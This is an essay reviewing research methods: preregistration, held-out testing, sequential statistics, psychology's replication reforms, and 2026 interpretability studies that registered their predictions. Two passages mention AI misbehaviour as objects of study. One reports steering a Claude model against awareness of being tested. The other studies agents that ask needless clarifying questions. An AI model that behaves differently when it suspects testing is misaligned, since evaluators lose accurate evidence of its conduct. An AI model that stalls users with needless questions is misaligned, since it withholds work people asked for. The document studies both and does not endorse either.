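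Both papers passed peer review. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later found, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), that both had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer. In their account, the matrices from the first explanation reorder a fixed set of arrows that the network has learned. This also produces the groups in the second explanation, because reorderings that send an arrow to the same place have the same effect on it.

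Wu, Jaburi and colleagues compared the explanations using a test that does not depend on interventions. A complete explanation should let a program prove that a network has some minimum accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input. For 100 networks, the program based on groups could not guarantee any accuracy above zero. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The researchers therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also caution that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the program may be based on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

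They then repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the group explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the explanation, but the predicted results supported it only weakly, because a network that worked differently could produce them too.

### The call for auditing

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues used this case to argue that interpretability needs a system for auditing its findings. They proposed an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results, which are now scattered across forums and chat servers. Researchers would also debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence came in. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and alert people who follow a claim if one of its assumptions turned out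 to be false.

Several of their draft guidelines address the choices described above. They advise testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting the failures, to avoid cherry-picked examples. They also advise running a method on random models or scrambled labels, to check whether it finds patterns in anything. Finally, they want audits to check whether a hypothesis came before or after the results.

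Researchers have little incentive to take part in the proposal, since checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and credit for small contributions would help, but the platform has no users yet. They answer the objection that standards would stifle new ideas by saying that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

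The two explanations support that warning. Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to inconsistent methods, but the second team had copied the first team's setup, and both had tested their theories with interventions. Both papers might well have passed a checklist. The third team made progress by using a more demanding test to compare the explanations directly. A platform could have prompted that comparison sooner, which seems a better argument for having one than the guidelines are.

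### Testing once on new data

A researcher can get some protection from confirmation bias, without a new institution, by setting aside some data as a held-out set before making any choices. The researcher tries as many layers, strengths and metrics as they like on the remaining data, picks one combination, and tests it once on the held-out set. If there is no real effect, that final test has a 5% chance of giving p < 0.05, no matter how many combinations the researcher tried before. Choosing the best of many results also doesn't inflate the held-out estimate of the effect.

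The held-out set gives this protection only if the researcher uses it once. A researcher who gets a disappointing result, adjusts the intervention's strength and tests again on the same set has started to select on the held-out data too. Splitting the data also makes the final test less precise. If half of 400 prompts go into each set, the margin of error in the final test is about 1.4 times as wide as with all 400. But researchers who study language models can often write or generate new prompts with little effort, so they have less reason than most scientists to reuse old ones.

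Held-out data reveals only errors that affect it differently from the data used for tuning. If all the prompts come from the same templates, a setting that depends on the templates' wording will pass the held-out test. Tuning that exploits a quirk of the judge model will also pass if the same judge scores both sets. As noted earlier, the rebuttal to AxBench may have this problem.

### Looking repeatedly at the same experiment

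Researchers often check an experiment while it is running and stop when the result looks convincing. This also gives them several chances to get a positive result. If there is no effect, running an ordinary significance test at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first p < 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%.

A p-value near the 0.05 threshold can cross it without new data. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), one p-value, adjusted for multiple comparisons, moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs on the same data. The program estimated p-values from 10,000 random patterns drawn from one stream shared by all the comparisons, so adding another model gave every later comparison new patterns. The paper discloses the interim looks and the shift, and its final analysis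 uses separate streams of 200,000 patterns. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether a researcher had stopped at 0.044 because it was below 0.05.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods that allow for such checking to experiments on a model's internals. The paper, published in July 2026, starts from a score between 0 and 1 for each intervention, such as the share of the original behaviour that a patch restores. For a number of tests n fixed in advance, the average score lies within

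√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is 0.043. The guarantee covers only one look at the data.

To cover every possible look, the method divides the 5% among all values of n, giving each a share of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. Replacing δ with δₙ in the formula gives a margin of 0.095 after 1,000 tests, more than twice the margin with δ. In return, the researcher can check after every test and stop at any time, while the chance that any interval misses the true average stays below 5%.

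A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and, after each score B, multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(B − m)

The gambler sets λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out any m for which the capital reaches 20. For example, with m = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, each perfect score of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.25, so 14 in a row raise it from 1 to 22.7 and rule out a true average of 0.5.

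The betting method needs fewer tests than the simpler one when scores vary little. For a known circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, patching restored an average of 97.2% of the behaviour. Establishing that the true average was at least 90% took 102 tests with the betting method and 1,875 with the simpler one. Asiaee also simulated a researcher who checked every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Across 500 runs of each configuration, the intervals still contained the true average at or above the guaranteed rate.

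The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures. Suppose an explanation fails on one kind of intervention, which makes up 10% of the cases the claim covers, and a researcher who suspects this makes it 55% of the tests. The unweighted failure rate would be 55%. The researcher therefore weights each result by its kind's share of the claim's cases divided by its share of the tests. Each failure then counts as 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, and the estimated failure rate returns to 10%. The sampling plan can change as results come in, as long as the researcher sets it before each test and always draws some tests from the original mix of cases.

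This flexibility does not necessarily save time. In two comparisons of five runs each, ordinary random sampling had a lower median number of tests than sampling that learned from earlier failures. When a researcher tries K circuits or components and reports the best, the guarantee also needs a correction. The simplest is to use δ/K instead of δ for each one.

The researcher still has to choose a metric. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified network and the original agreed 67.4% of the time when the score counted matching answers. A score that compared their full output probabilities gave 57.8%, and the two intervals did not overlap. More tests would make both figures more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

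## What psychology's replication reforms achieved

Experimental psychologists faced the problem of flexible analysis well before interpretability researchers did. Around 2011, Daryl Bem published experiments in a leading journal that seemed to show that people can sense the future. As *Study preregistration* recounts, critics noticed that much of ordinary psychology used similar methods, so its findings might be just as unreliable. Psychologists have since changed how they plan and publish experiments, and some have measured whether the changes helped.

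### A song that made people younger

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, set out to support a false claim with real data and standard statistics. In their report, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or "Kalimba", an instrumental that came with Windows 7, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the students who heard the Beatles were younger, with an average age of 20.1 years compared with 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040).

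A song can't change anyone's date of birth. Simmons and colleagues then disclosed what the report had left out. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, "Hot Potato", and had asked ten other questions, including the students' political orientation and the square root of 100. They had analysed the data after every ten or so participants, with no plan for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and was no longer significant (p = 0.33).

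They then simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice would get p < 0.05.

| What the researcher can choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after testing 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
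| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher who uses all four freedoms is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist. Real studies offer many such choices. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 articles and found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, all defensible cut-offs.

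As a remedy, they proposed requiring authors to disclose when they had planned to stop collecting data, list every measure and condition, and report results with and without any exclusions and adjustments.

### Repeating the experiments

The simulations couldn't show how often published findings were wrong, so 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. They nearly always used the original authors' materials and advice when these were available. The Open Science Collaboration reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) that 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the experience of either team did, which makes it less likely that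 the replicators' lack of skill caused most of the failures.

The SCORE project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered more of the social sciences. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%). Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each paper once lowered the rate to 49.3%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one variable that the other explains, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

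Some decline was to be expected because the project repeated only positive findings, which chance tends to inflate. The best of twenty steering settings tends to do worse on new prompts for the same reason. Small samples in the replications are a less likely explanation for the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, though the chance was lower if the true effect was much smaller.

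Tyner and colleagues also applied thirteen definitions of successful replication, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data and checking whether the combined effect was significant, so a strong original result could outweigh a failed replication. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. A large replication has a narrow interval, so it can fail this test even when it confirms that the effect exists, because the effect is smaller than first reported.

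Someone who chose the definition of replication after seeing the data could therefore report that about a quarter or about three quarters of the findings had replicated. A claim that a finding replicated needs a rule fixed in advance, as much as a claim that an intervention worked does.

The success rate for psychology papers in SCORE was 49.0%, but this doesn't show that psychology had improved since the earlier project's 36%. The two projects sampled different journals, and with samples of 58 papers and 100 studies, chance could produce a gap of 13 points. Success rates in SCORE as a whole also didn't differ significantly by year of publication.

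A successful replication doesn't establish that the original explanation was right. Tyner and colleagues point out that the original study and the replication may share a confounding factor or faulty measure. For example, a politeness vector that raises a politeness score by shortening answers would pass every replication that used the same score. Exact repetition is even less informative for language models than for people, because the same code, model and prompts will usually give nearly the same numbers. Writing new prompts or testing another model is the closest equivalent to recruiting new participants.

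### Five reforms and the errors they target

Preregistration targets decisions that researchers make after seeing the results, such as choosing a favourable analysis or presenting a hypothesis invented to fit the data as if it had come first. Psychologists call the second practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". In the Beatles experiment, a preregistration would have had to name date of birth as the outcome and father's age as the only adjustment, and nobody would have had a reason to choose that combination in advance.

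A preregistered study with a disappointing result can still go unpublished. Registered Reports target this problem, known as publication bias. A journal reviews the research question, methods and analysis plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. They may add other analyses afterwards. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe it as a way to evaluate research without knowing its outcome.

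Blinding usually guards against bias from the expectations of participants and raters, as in the rating studies described earlier. Researchers can also blind themselves by scrambling the group labels until they have decided which data to exclude.

Manipulation checks test whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change. Suppose psychologists believe that anxiety makes people overestimate risks. They show one group a frightening film, but that group rates the risk of a plane crash no higher than people who didn't see it. Either the theory is wrong or the film didn't frighten people, and asking participants how anxious they feel helps to tell which.

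The same problem arises when researchers steer a model's internal state to study the effects of that state. For example, Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 against awareness of being tested, but this apparently had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness. Unchanged behaviour would therefore have been weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter.

Passing a manipulation check doesn't rule out side effects, since a frightening film may also disgust people. The check also gives researchers a new way to report selectively, by silently dropping treatments that fail it. Simmons and colleagues therefore wanted authors to report failed manipulations.

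Larger samples make a study less likely to miss a real effect and less likely to exaggerate it. With 20 people per group, the observed difference between the groups has to be about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.5, the study will detect it only about a third of the time, and will exaggerate it whenever it does. With 64 people per group, the chance of detection rises to 80% and the exaggeration is much smaller. By this standard, the minimum of 20 per group that Simmons and colleagues proposed in 2011 was low.

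### Fewer positive results

If Registered Reports prevent selective reporting, they should contain fewer positive results than ordinary papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers.

A rival explanation is that researchers use Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, since someone who expects a negative result has the most to gain from a promise to publish it. Many Registered Reports are also replications, often of findings that somebody already doubts. *Positive result rates in psychology*, an early version of the comparison, found positive results in 36% of the replications and 54% of the original studies. The difference was not significant, but even the rate for original studies was far below the 96% for standard reports.

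A simple calculation shows how much riskier hypotheses could explain. If t is the share of hypotheses that are true, and power is the chance that a study detects a true effect, then without selective reporting

share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

With 90% power, a 44% rate of positive results in Registered Reports means that about 46% of the hypotheses were true, which is plausible for a mixture of new ideas and doubtful old ones. But the same power can't produce the 96% rate in ordinary papers, because only 90% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. So riskier hypotheses may explain the low rate in Registered Reports, but something else must have raised the rate in ordinary papers. Part of the excess may come from the scoring, which counted partly supported hypotheses as positive. Selective publication and flexible analysis are the most likely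 explanations for the rest.

O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. Among the papers with identifiable hypotheses, the Registered Reports found at least partial support for 46% of their hypotheses on average, compared with 78% for the ordinary papers.

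The gap is 32 points, compared with 52 in the first comparison. The matching may have made it smaller, but so may O'Mahony's counting of every hypothesis rather than only the first. Matching by topic also can't ensure that the hypotheses were equally likely to be true. Still, a large difference remains between papers on similar topics in the same journals.

Some evidence suggests that poor experiments don't explain the negative results in Registered Reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria, eight of them before learning the results. The Registered Reports scored much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and about the same for novelty and creativity.

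In *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, the Center for Open Science quotes its research director, one of the study's lead authors, as cautioning that studies were not randomly assigned to the registered report format. More careful researchers may be more likely to choose it.

### Preregistration without a promise to publish

The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. A later comparison, which excluded Registered Reports, paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others from the same year that had similar reference lists.

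| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |
| Sample size based on a power calculation | 55% | 23% |

The preregistered studies had larger, better-planned samples but just as many positive results. Their effects were slightly smaller on average, but the difference was not significant. Larger samples detect more true effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

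This result does not prove that preregistration fails to prevent false positives. The 99% interval for the difference in positive results is compatible with a true rate for preregistered studies of anywhere from roughly 55% to 79%. The two groups also needed different counting rules. The count for preregistered studies covered the preregistered hypotheses, while the count for the others covered nearly every result that the paper did not label as exploratory or as a check, including minor ones that the researchers may never have predicted. This broader count probably explains why the rate for ordinary papers was 68% here and 96% in the study by Scheel and colleagues, and it could hide a real difference between the groups on their main hypotheses.

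If the contrast between preregistration and Registered Reports is real, the journal's promise to publish may matter more than the dated record of the plan. Journals can still reject a preregistered study because its results are negative, and researchers can decide not to write it up.

Researchers also often depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports* describes a check of 385 preregistered studies and Registered Reports, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of those papers (16%) fully followed the registered plan, and on average the papers matched 60% of the registered details. A departure can be sensible, for instance when equipment fails, but readers can judge whether it was only if the paper mentions the change.

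### The retraction of a success story

In 2023, the reforms appeared to have strong evidence in their favour. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick et al., 2023) reported that new findings replicated well when laboratories used rigorous practices such as preregistration. Its co-authors included Leif Nelson, who had also co-written *False-Positive Psychology*, and Brian Nosek, the head of the Center for Open Science.

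*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, after two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, prompted an investigation of more than seven months. The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but the investigation found no preregistration for the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title. The retraction notice also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". One of the critics commented online that the project originally set out to study the "decline effect", the tendency of effects to shrink when researchers repeat the studies.

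In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024) describes reviewing the case for the journal. The paper in question also claimed that its pilot studies were preregistered, but she searched the project's public files and found only a handful of preregistration records. Two earlier reviewers had complained that the paper gave too little detail on the pilots, but the journal published it anyway.

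A paper's claim to be preregistered is therefore unverified until someone checks each hypothesis and measure against the record. The authors' expertise did not make this check unnecessary, since some of them knew the dangers of flexible analysis as well as anyone. Critics could show that the claim was false because the preregistration files were public, but doing so still took months of unpaid work.

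The retraction removes a study that seemed to show that rigorous practices make findings more replicable, but it doesn't show that they fail to do so. The replication rate depended on the definition of success here too. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam magazine, reports that only 71% of the paper's replications succeeded by an alternative measure.

### Weak theories and exploratory work

Some critics think the reforms address the wrong problem. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that they are necessary but not sufficient, because a field whose findings all replicate could still have only a collection of unconnected results. Jessica also warns against expecting a few simple rituals to produce solid science.

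The objection is strongest where a theory predicts very little. In another experiment, Simmons and colleagues found that students felt older after hearing a children's song. They called this a contrast effect, but if the students had felt younger, a researcher could have said that the song brought back childhood. A preregistered prediction that the song will "affect" how old people feel would fit either result, so it can't count against either explanation. A prediction that a steering vector will "influence tone" has the same weakness.

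Preregistration can't make a vague theory precise, but it does show readers how little the researcher risked being wrong. A commenter on Jessica's post adds that it also helps indirectly, because researchers have less reason to run bad studies if strong-looking results are harder to get from them. According to these replies, preregistration is useful as a test of predictions, but better theories and measures have to come from other work.

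Simmons and colleagues also address the worry that the new rules discourage exploration, since researchers often can't know in advance which measure will respond to a treatment. They answer that researchers should explore, but should either report the work as exploratory or repeat the successful design and analysis exactly on new data. A looser follow-up isn't enough, because changing the design gives the researcher the same choices again. Their own two experiments seemed to support each other, but one compared "Hot Potato" with "Kalimba" and measured how old participants felt, while the other compared a Beatles song with "Kalimba" and measured participants' actual age.

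## Interpretability studies that fixed their predictions in advance

In 2026, several groups of interpretability researchers separated exploration from testing, as psychologists recommend. They used one set of data to choose layers, directions and pass marks, wrote these down, and then tested their predictions on another set, where many of them failed.

### Wrong signs in mathematics

Language models sometimes get a long calculation right except for one plus or minus sign. Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 instead of 83 as the determinant of a matrix because it wrote a minus where a plus belonged. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the layers that produce these signs. They studied five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts (a calculus method that introduces a minus sign at each step). They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers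 and a direction, and kept 2,253 others for testing.

The direction is the one that most raises the logit for "−" relative to "+". To steer a model away from writing a minus, they subtracted a multiple of a layer's component along this direction. A multiple of 1 removes the component, as in ordinary ablation. The main test used a multiple of 3, which reverses the component's sign and doubles its size, so a component of 5 becomes −10.

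Agarwal and colleagues wrote a plan for each model and a separate one for Llama on integrals. Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, they committed each plan, with its test cases and chosen layers, to a version-control repository before testing the model it covered. Each plan had six predictions, most with numerical pass marks. Roughly, they predicted that the wrong sign would overtake the right one late in the network, that the chosen layers would push toward the wrong sign, that the direction would separate the two signs, that removing the direction would weaken the wrong sign, that right answers would respond in a stated way, and that steering would change the sign while a random direction would not. For Phi-4, they predicted instead that steering would fail.

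| Model | Plan committed | Predictions met | Wrong signs decided in the last quarter of layers (determinants) | Wrong minus signs changed (determinants) | Wrong minus signs changed (integrals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 31 August | 6 of 6 | 94% | 35% | 93% |
| Qwen | 31 August | 5 of 6 | 80% | 24% | 40% |
| Gemma | 13 September | 1 of 5 | 72% | 41% | 54% |
| Mistral | 14 September | 5 of 6 | 95% | 34% | 70% |
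| Phi | 15 September | 6 of 6 | 97% | 4% | 4% |

In total, 23 of 29 predictions succeeded. Gemma has only five predictions because Agarwal and colleagues withdrew one pass mark before measuring anything. They added Llama's steering test after committing the plan for that model, and they label the test exploratory. Without it, 22 of 28 predictions succeeded. The pass marks also differed in difficulty. Steering had to change at least 20% of Mistral's signs on determinants and 40% on integrals, but only 5% of Gemma's, and Qwen's plan set no minimum.

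The plan for Gemma named layers 55 and 58, but the test data pointed to layers 58 and 60. Agarwal and colleagues still scored the predictions at the planned layers, and four failed. However, the main text uses layers 58 and 60 and describes them as fixed on the earlier data, which contradicts the appendix. The one prediction that succeeded may also have been scored at layers 58 and 60, because its count of 18 changed signs equals the total in the paper's table for steering at those layers. Readers can spot these discrepancies only because the appendix lists what the plan contained.

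### Finding the error without being able to correct it

Phi provides the evidence for the paper's title. Its wrong signs appeared late more consistently than any other model's, yet steering changed only 4% of them. Steering had changed a similarly small share in the earlier data (2 of 91), so if Agarwal and colleagues ran that test before writing the plan, they predicted that a known result would recur on new cases. That is still useful to test, but it is a less risky prediction than using a theory to predict that steering would fail.

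Whether Phi resists steering also depends on the measure. On determinants, steering rarely changed Phi's wrong signs, but it reduced their lead by 9.0 logits on average, compared with 4.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Mistral. The signs rarely changed because their median lead was 17.8 logits before steering. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted the steering strength to each case, about half of them changed.

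Even in the models that responded, steering did not target errors specifically. At the same strength, it turned 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs on determinants into plus signs and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong", so steering helps only if you already know which minus signs are mistakes. Copying in an average activation from correct solutions corrected almost no errors. All these tests replayed the model's own text and examined a single token, so they don't show that steering leads to a correct final answer.

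### Two rules that failed

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) tested whether knowing where a behaviour arises helps researchers to retrain it. The study looked at agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which one, although there is only one. In each of five models, the researchers found a layer where changing the activation along one direction turned 72% to 100% of these questions into actions.

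They then compared retraining only the layers around that point with retraining all layers. To pass, a retrained model had to reduce a simulated supervisor's workload by at least half and lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, among other criteria. In Qwen, retraining the selected layers passed and retraining all layers failed. In Gemma, the results were reversed.

The direction for asking resembled a direction for writing style less in Qwen (a cosine of 0.12) than in Gemma (0.52). Zavattari and colleagues therefore wrote down a rule that selective retraining works when the cosine is low. The next model, OLMo-3, had a cosine of 0.07. But selective retraining cut its legitimate questions from 94 to 79, while retraining all layers left them at 94.

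Zavattari and colleagues wrote a second rule, based on how deep in the network the behaviour arises, and agreed to stop if both rules made the same wrong prediction. For Phi-4, the original rule predicted that selective retraining would pass, while the new one predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. It lost only 9 but reduced the workload by just 28%, too little to pass, so both rules were wrong. The stopping condition did not cover this case, but they followed its intent and did not propose a third rule.

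Two further runs of the whole Phi-4 experiment make that verdict less certain. Selective retraining lost 11 legitimate questions in one run, as the new rule had predicted, but passed in the other, as the original rule had predicted. Fixing a prediction in advance doesn't help much if the result changes from run to run, so a plan also needs to state how many runs will be used to judge the prediction.

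Zavattari and colleagues kept their predictions in private project notes. They do not call this pre-registration, because readers have only their word that the predictions came before the results.

### A reversal, and predictions without a verdict

In July, *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) reported the opposite of the predicted result. Holonomy measures how far a pair of reference directions rotates when carried around a small loop, here in the space of a Gemma model's activations. Richards predicted more of it in planes defined by two active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than in planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. The plan set 25% as the smallest difference that would matter. It also defined four verdicts, one each for a 95% interval above, below or across that mark, and one for when no fair comparison was possible.

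Across 390 starting activations, the planes with two active features had 26% less holonomy (95% interval 14% to 36%). A prediction that size alone would increase holonomy also failed. A third prediction, about the order of three kinds of plane, could not be judged because the random planes were too different in size for a fair comparison.

The plan ensured that Richards reported the reversal, but it didn't establish the cause. The active pairs also had the strongest activations, so the reversal may be due to activation strength rather than meaning. In a later exploratory check, distortion in the measurement accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference. One planned safeguard was impossible because it required estimating how 2,304 dimensions vary together from only 390 points. The study also did not change the model's behaviour, so it tests a theory about geometry rather than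 an intervention.

Li and Sreedhar (2026) made many more predictions in *Natural Ungrokking*, which studies small models that learn a rule during training and then lose it. One model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". It scored 94% on such items early in training but later fell to nearly zero. Editing the training text so that "he" followed girls' names destroyed the rule in models that normally keep it, but adding text that supported the rule did not restore it in models that lose it.

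Of 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. Li and Sreedhar had defined in advance when a test would not count, for example if the edited text also damaged unrelated abilities. This excluded one test that would otherwise have passed. Without such a rule, researchers could keep the invalid tests that support their predictions and discard the rest. Success also varied by type of prediction. Both predictions about where the boundary between surviving and lost rules would fall were wrong, while all three scoreable predictions about destroying the pronoun rule were right.

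Another June study's headline differs from its preregistered result. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of its 128 subnetworks, called experts. They chose six groups of 16 experts that seemed to specialise in areas such as Arabic or mathematics. For the prediction to hold, ablating a group had to harm performance in its own area more than ablating 16 random experts did, and harm any other area at most a third as much as its own.

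Three groups passed, but the abstract emphasises that only the Arabic group also passed a stricter rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. The caution is reasonable, since the Spanish group passed by 0.002 and failed when the experimenters repeated the test at full numerical precision. However, the result under the stricter rule also fits the paper's message that apparent specialisation "mostly dissolves", so the preregistered count of three should come first.

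| Study | Record of the plan | Met | Not met | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Commits in their own repository | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Zavattari and colleagues (rules for retraining) | Private notes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Richards | Commits in a public repository, later archived elsewhere | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Li and Sreedhar | Tagged version in their own repository | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Salomone and colleagues | List of expert groups, released with the results | 3 | 3 | 0 |

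The studies' success rates are not comparable, because some researchers predicted near certainties and others made riskier predictions. The studies are also few and self-selected, since the researchers chose to preregister and then to publish. None of the studies was a Registered Report, and researchers whose predictions failed in uninteresting ways may have published nothing.

### What each kind of record proves

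A researcher who has privately written down "selective retraining will pass" is less likely to later remember having expected it to fail. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of network design, describes an internal journal of 130 predictions, of which 83 met their threshold, 14 were right only about the direction and 29 were refuted. Such a journal makes failures harder to forget, but outsiders can't tell when each entry was written.

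Commits in the authors' own repository also let readers see every change to the plan. They are weak evidence of when it was written, because the dates come from the authors' computers and authors can rewrite the history before releasing it. Publishing each commit immediately is safer, since other people may then hold copies. Some researchers also use software to enforce the order of steps. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a program kept the test data sealed unless the plan was committed and unchanged. This prevents accidents and impulsive second looks, but the people who wrote the program could still bypass it.

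A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one comma produces a different code. Publishing a plan's hash lets readers check that the plan they receive is the one that was hashed. The hash proves the plan's date only if somebody else recorded it at the time. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a hash for a plan frozen on 26 October, but states that the date appears only in a private repository and has no independent timestamp. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) similarly describes its hashes and timestamps as local records.

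A third-party registry such as OSF or AsPredicted dates each plan, so authors can't backdate it. But both registries let authors keep a plan private until they choose to release it. A researcher could file plans for ten tests and reveal only a successful one. Publishing each plan as soon as it is filed prevents this.

A timestamp on a registered plan doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment. In psychology, recruiting participants takes time and leaves records, so a plan dated before recruitment is good evidence that the data did not yet exist. But a steering experiment may take minutes, and training one of Li and Sreedhar's small models took only about half an hour on one processor. A researcher can therefore try an experiment, register it and run it again as confirmation, all in one day.

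The best protection is to test on something the researcher could not have used earlier. A colleague could write the test prompts after the registration date, or the plan could name a model that its developer has not yet released. Li and Sreedhar have recorded their predictions and set aside 18 trained models that they say they have never evaluated. This is weaker protection, because readers have to take their word for it.

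### The case for registering computational experiments

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed preregistration for machine learning studies that predict outcomes from data. Such studies already use a held-out test set, but researchers may reuse it or choose the question that gives the most impressive answer. For example, a model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least 10 reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation.

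Researchers fill in the proposed template in two stages. Before training, they record the question, data, measure of success and baselines. Before opening the test set, they record the final model and how they trained it. In an interview study, machine learning researchers tried the template on an example task, and several might have produced biased estimates without it. This suggests that the template can catch real mistakes, but interviews can't measure how often it would.

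*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* extends the argument to behavioural experiments on language models, where researchers write their own prompts and often have no standard test set. It reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Depending on the version, models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. The proposed template requires exact model versions, full prompts, rules for excluding answers and, if a judge model scores the results, that model's version and prompt.

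The paper answers six objections to registration. One, from economists who use language models as simulated people, is that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". The paper replies that researchers need more restraint when experiments are cheap, because they can more easily search for a favourable version. This explains why restraint matters, but it doesn't show that registration provides it, because researchers can do the same search before they register.

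The paper partly concedes this when it answers the objection that people can manipulate preregistration. It proposes that researchers disclose earlier trials, which depends on their honesty, although having to put a false statement on record makes deception riskier. Disclosure should still help honest researchers, who may otherwise forget that they chose the fifteenth prompt because the first fourteen failed.

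The paper argues that researchers who prefer estimation or prediction to significance tests can register estimates and prediction scores just as easily. In response to the worry that preregistration would prevent accidental discoveries, it agrees with Simmons and colleagues that researchers should label exploration as such. Chen, for example, lists which analyses were preregistered and which were not.

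Another objection is that any single registered version is arbitrary. The paper suggests registering a range of versions and a rule for combining them, much as Mahale did for the 15,840 ways of finding a circuit. This is the most convincing answer for experiments that don't take much compute, because a researcher who must report every version gains little by knowing which one works best.

Publishing code lets others rerun an experiment, which some people think is enough. The paper argues that the code reproduces only the final version and doesn't reveal the abandoned ones. This is right, but open code also lets critics try new prompts and models, which may reveal a fragile result more reliably than a dated plan. Open code and a dated plan work best together.

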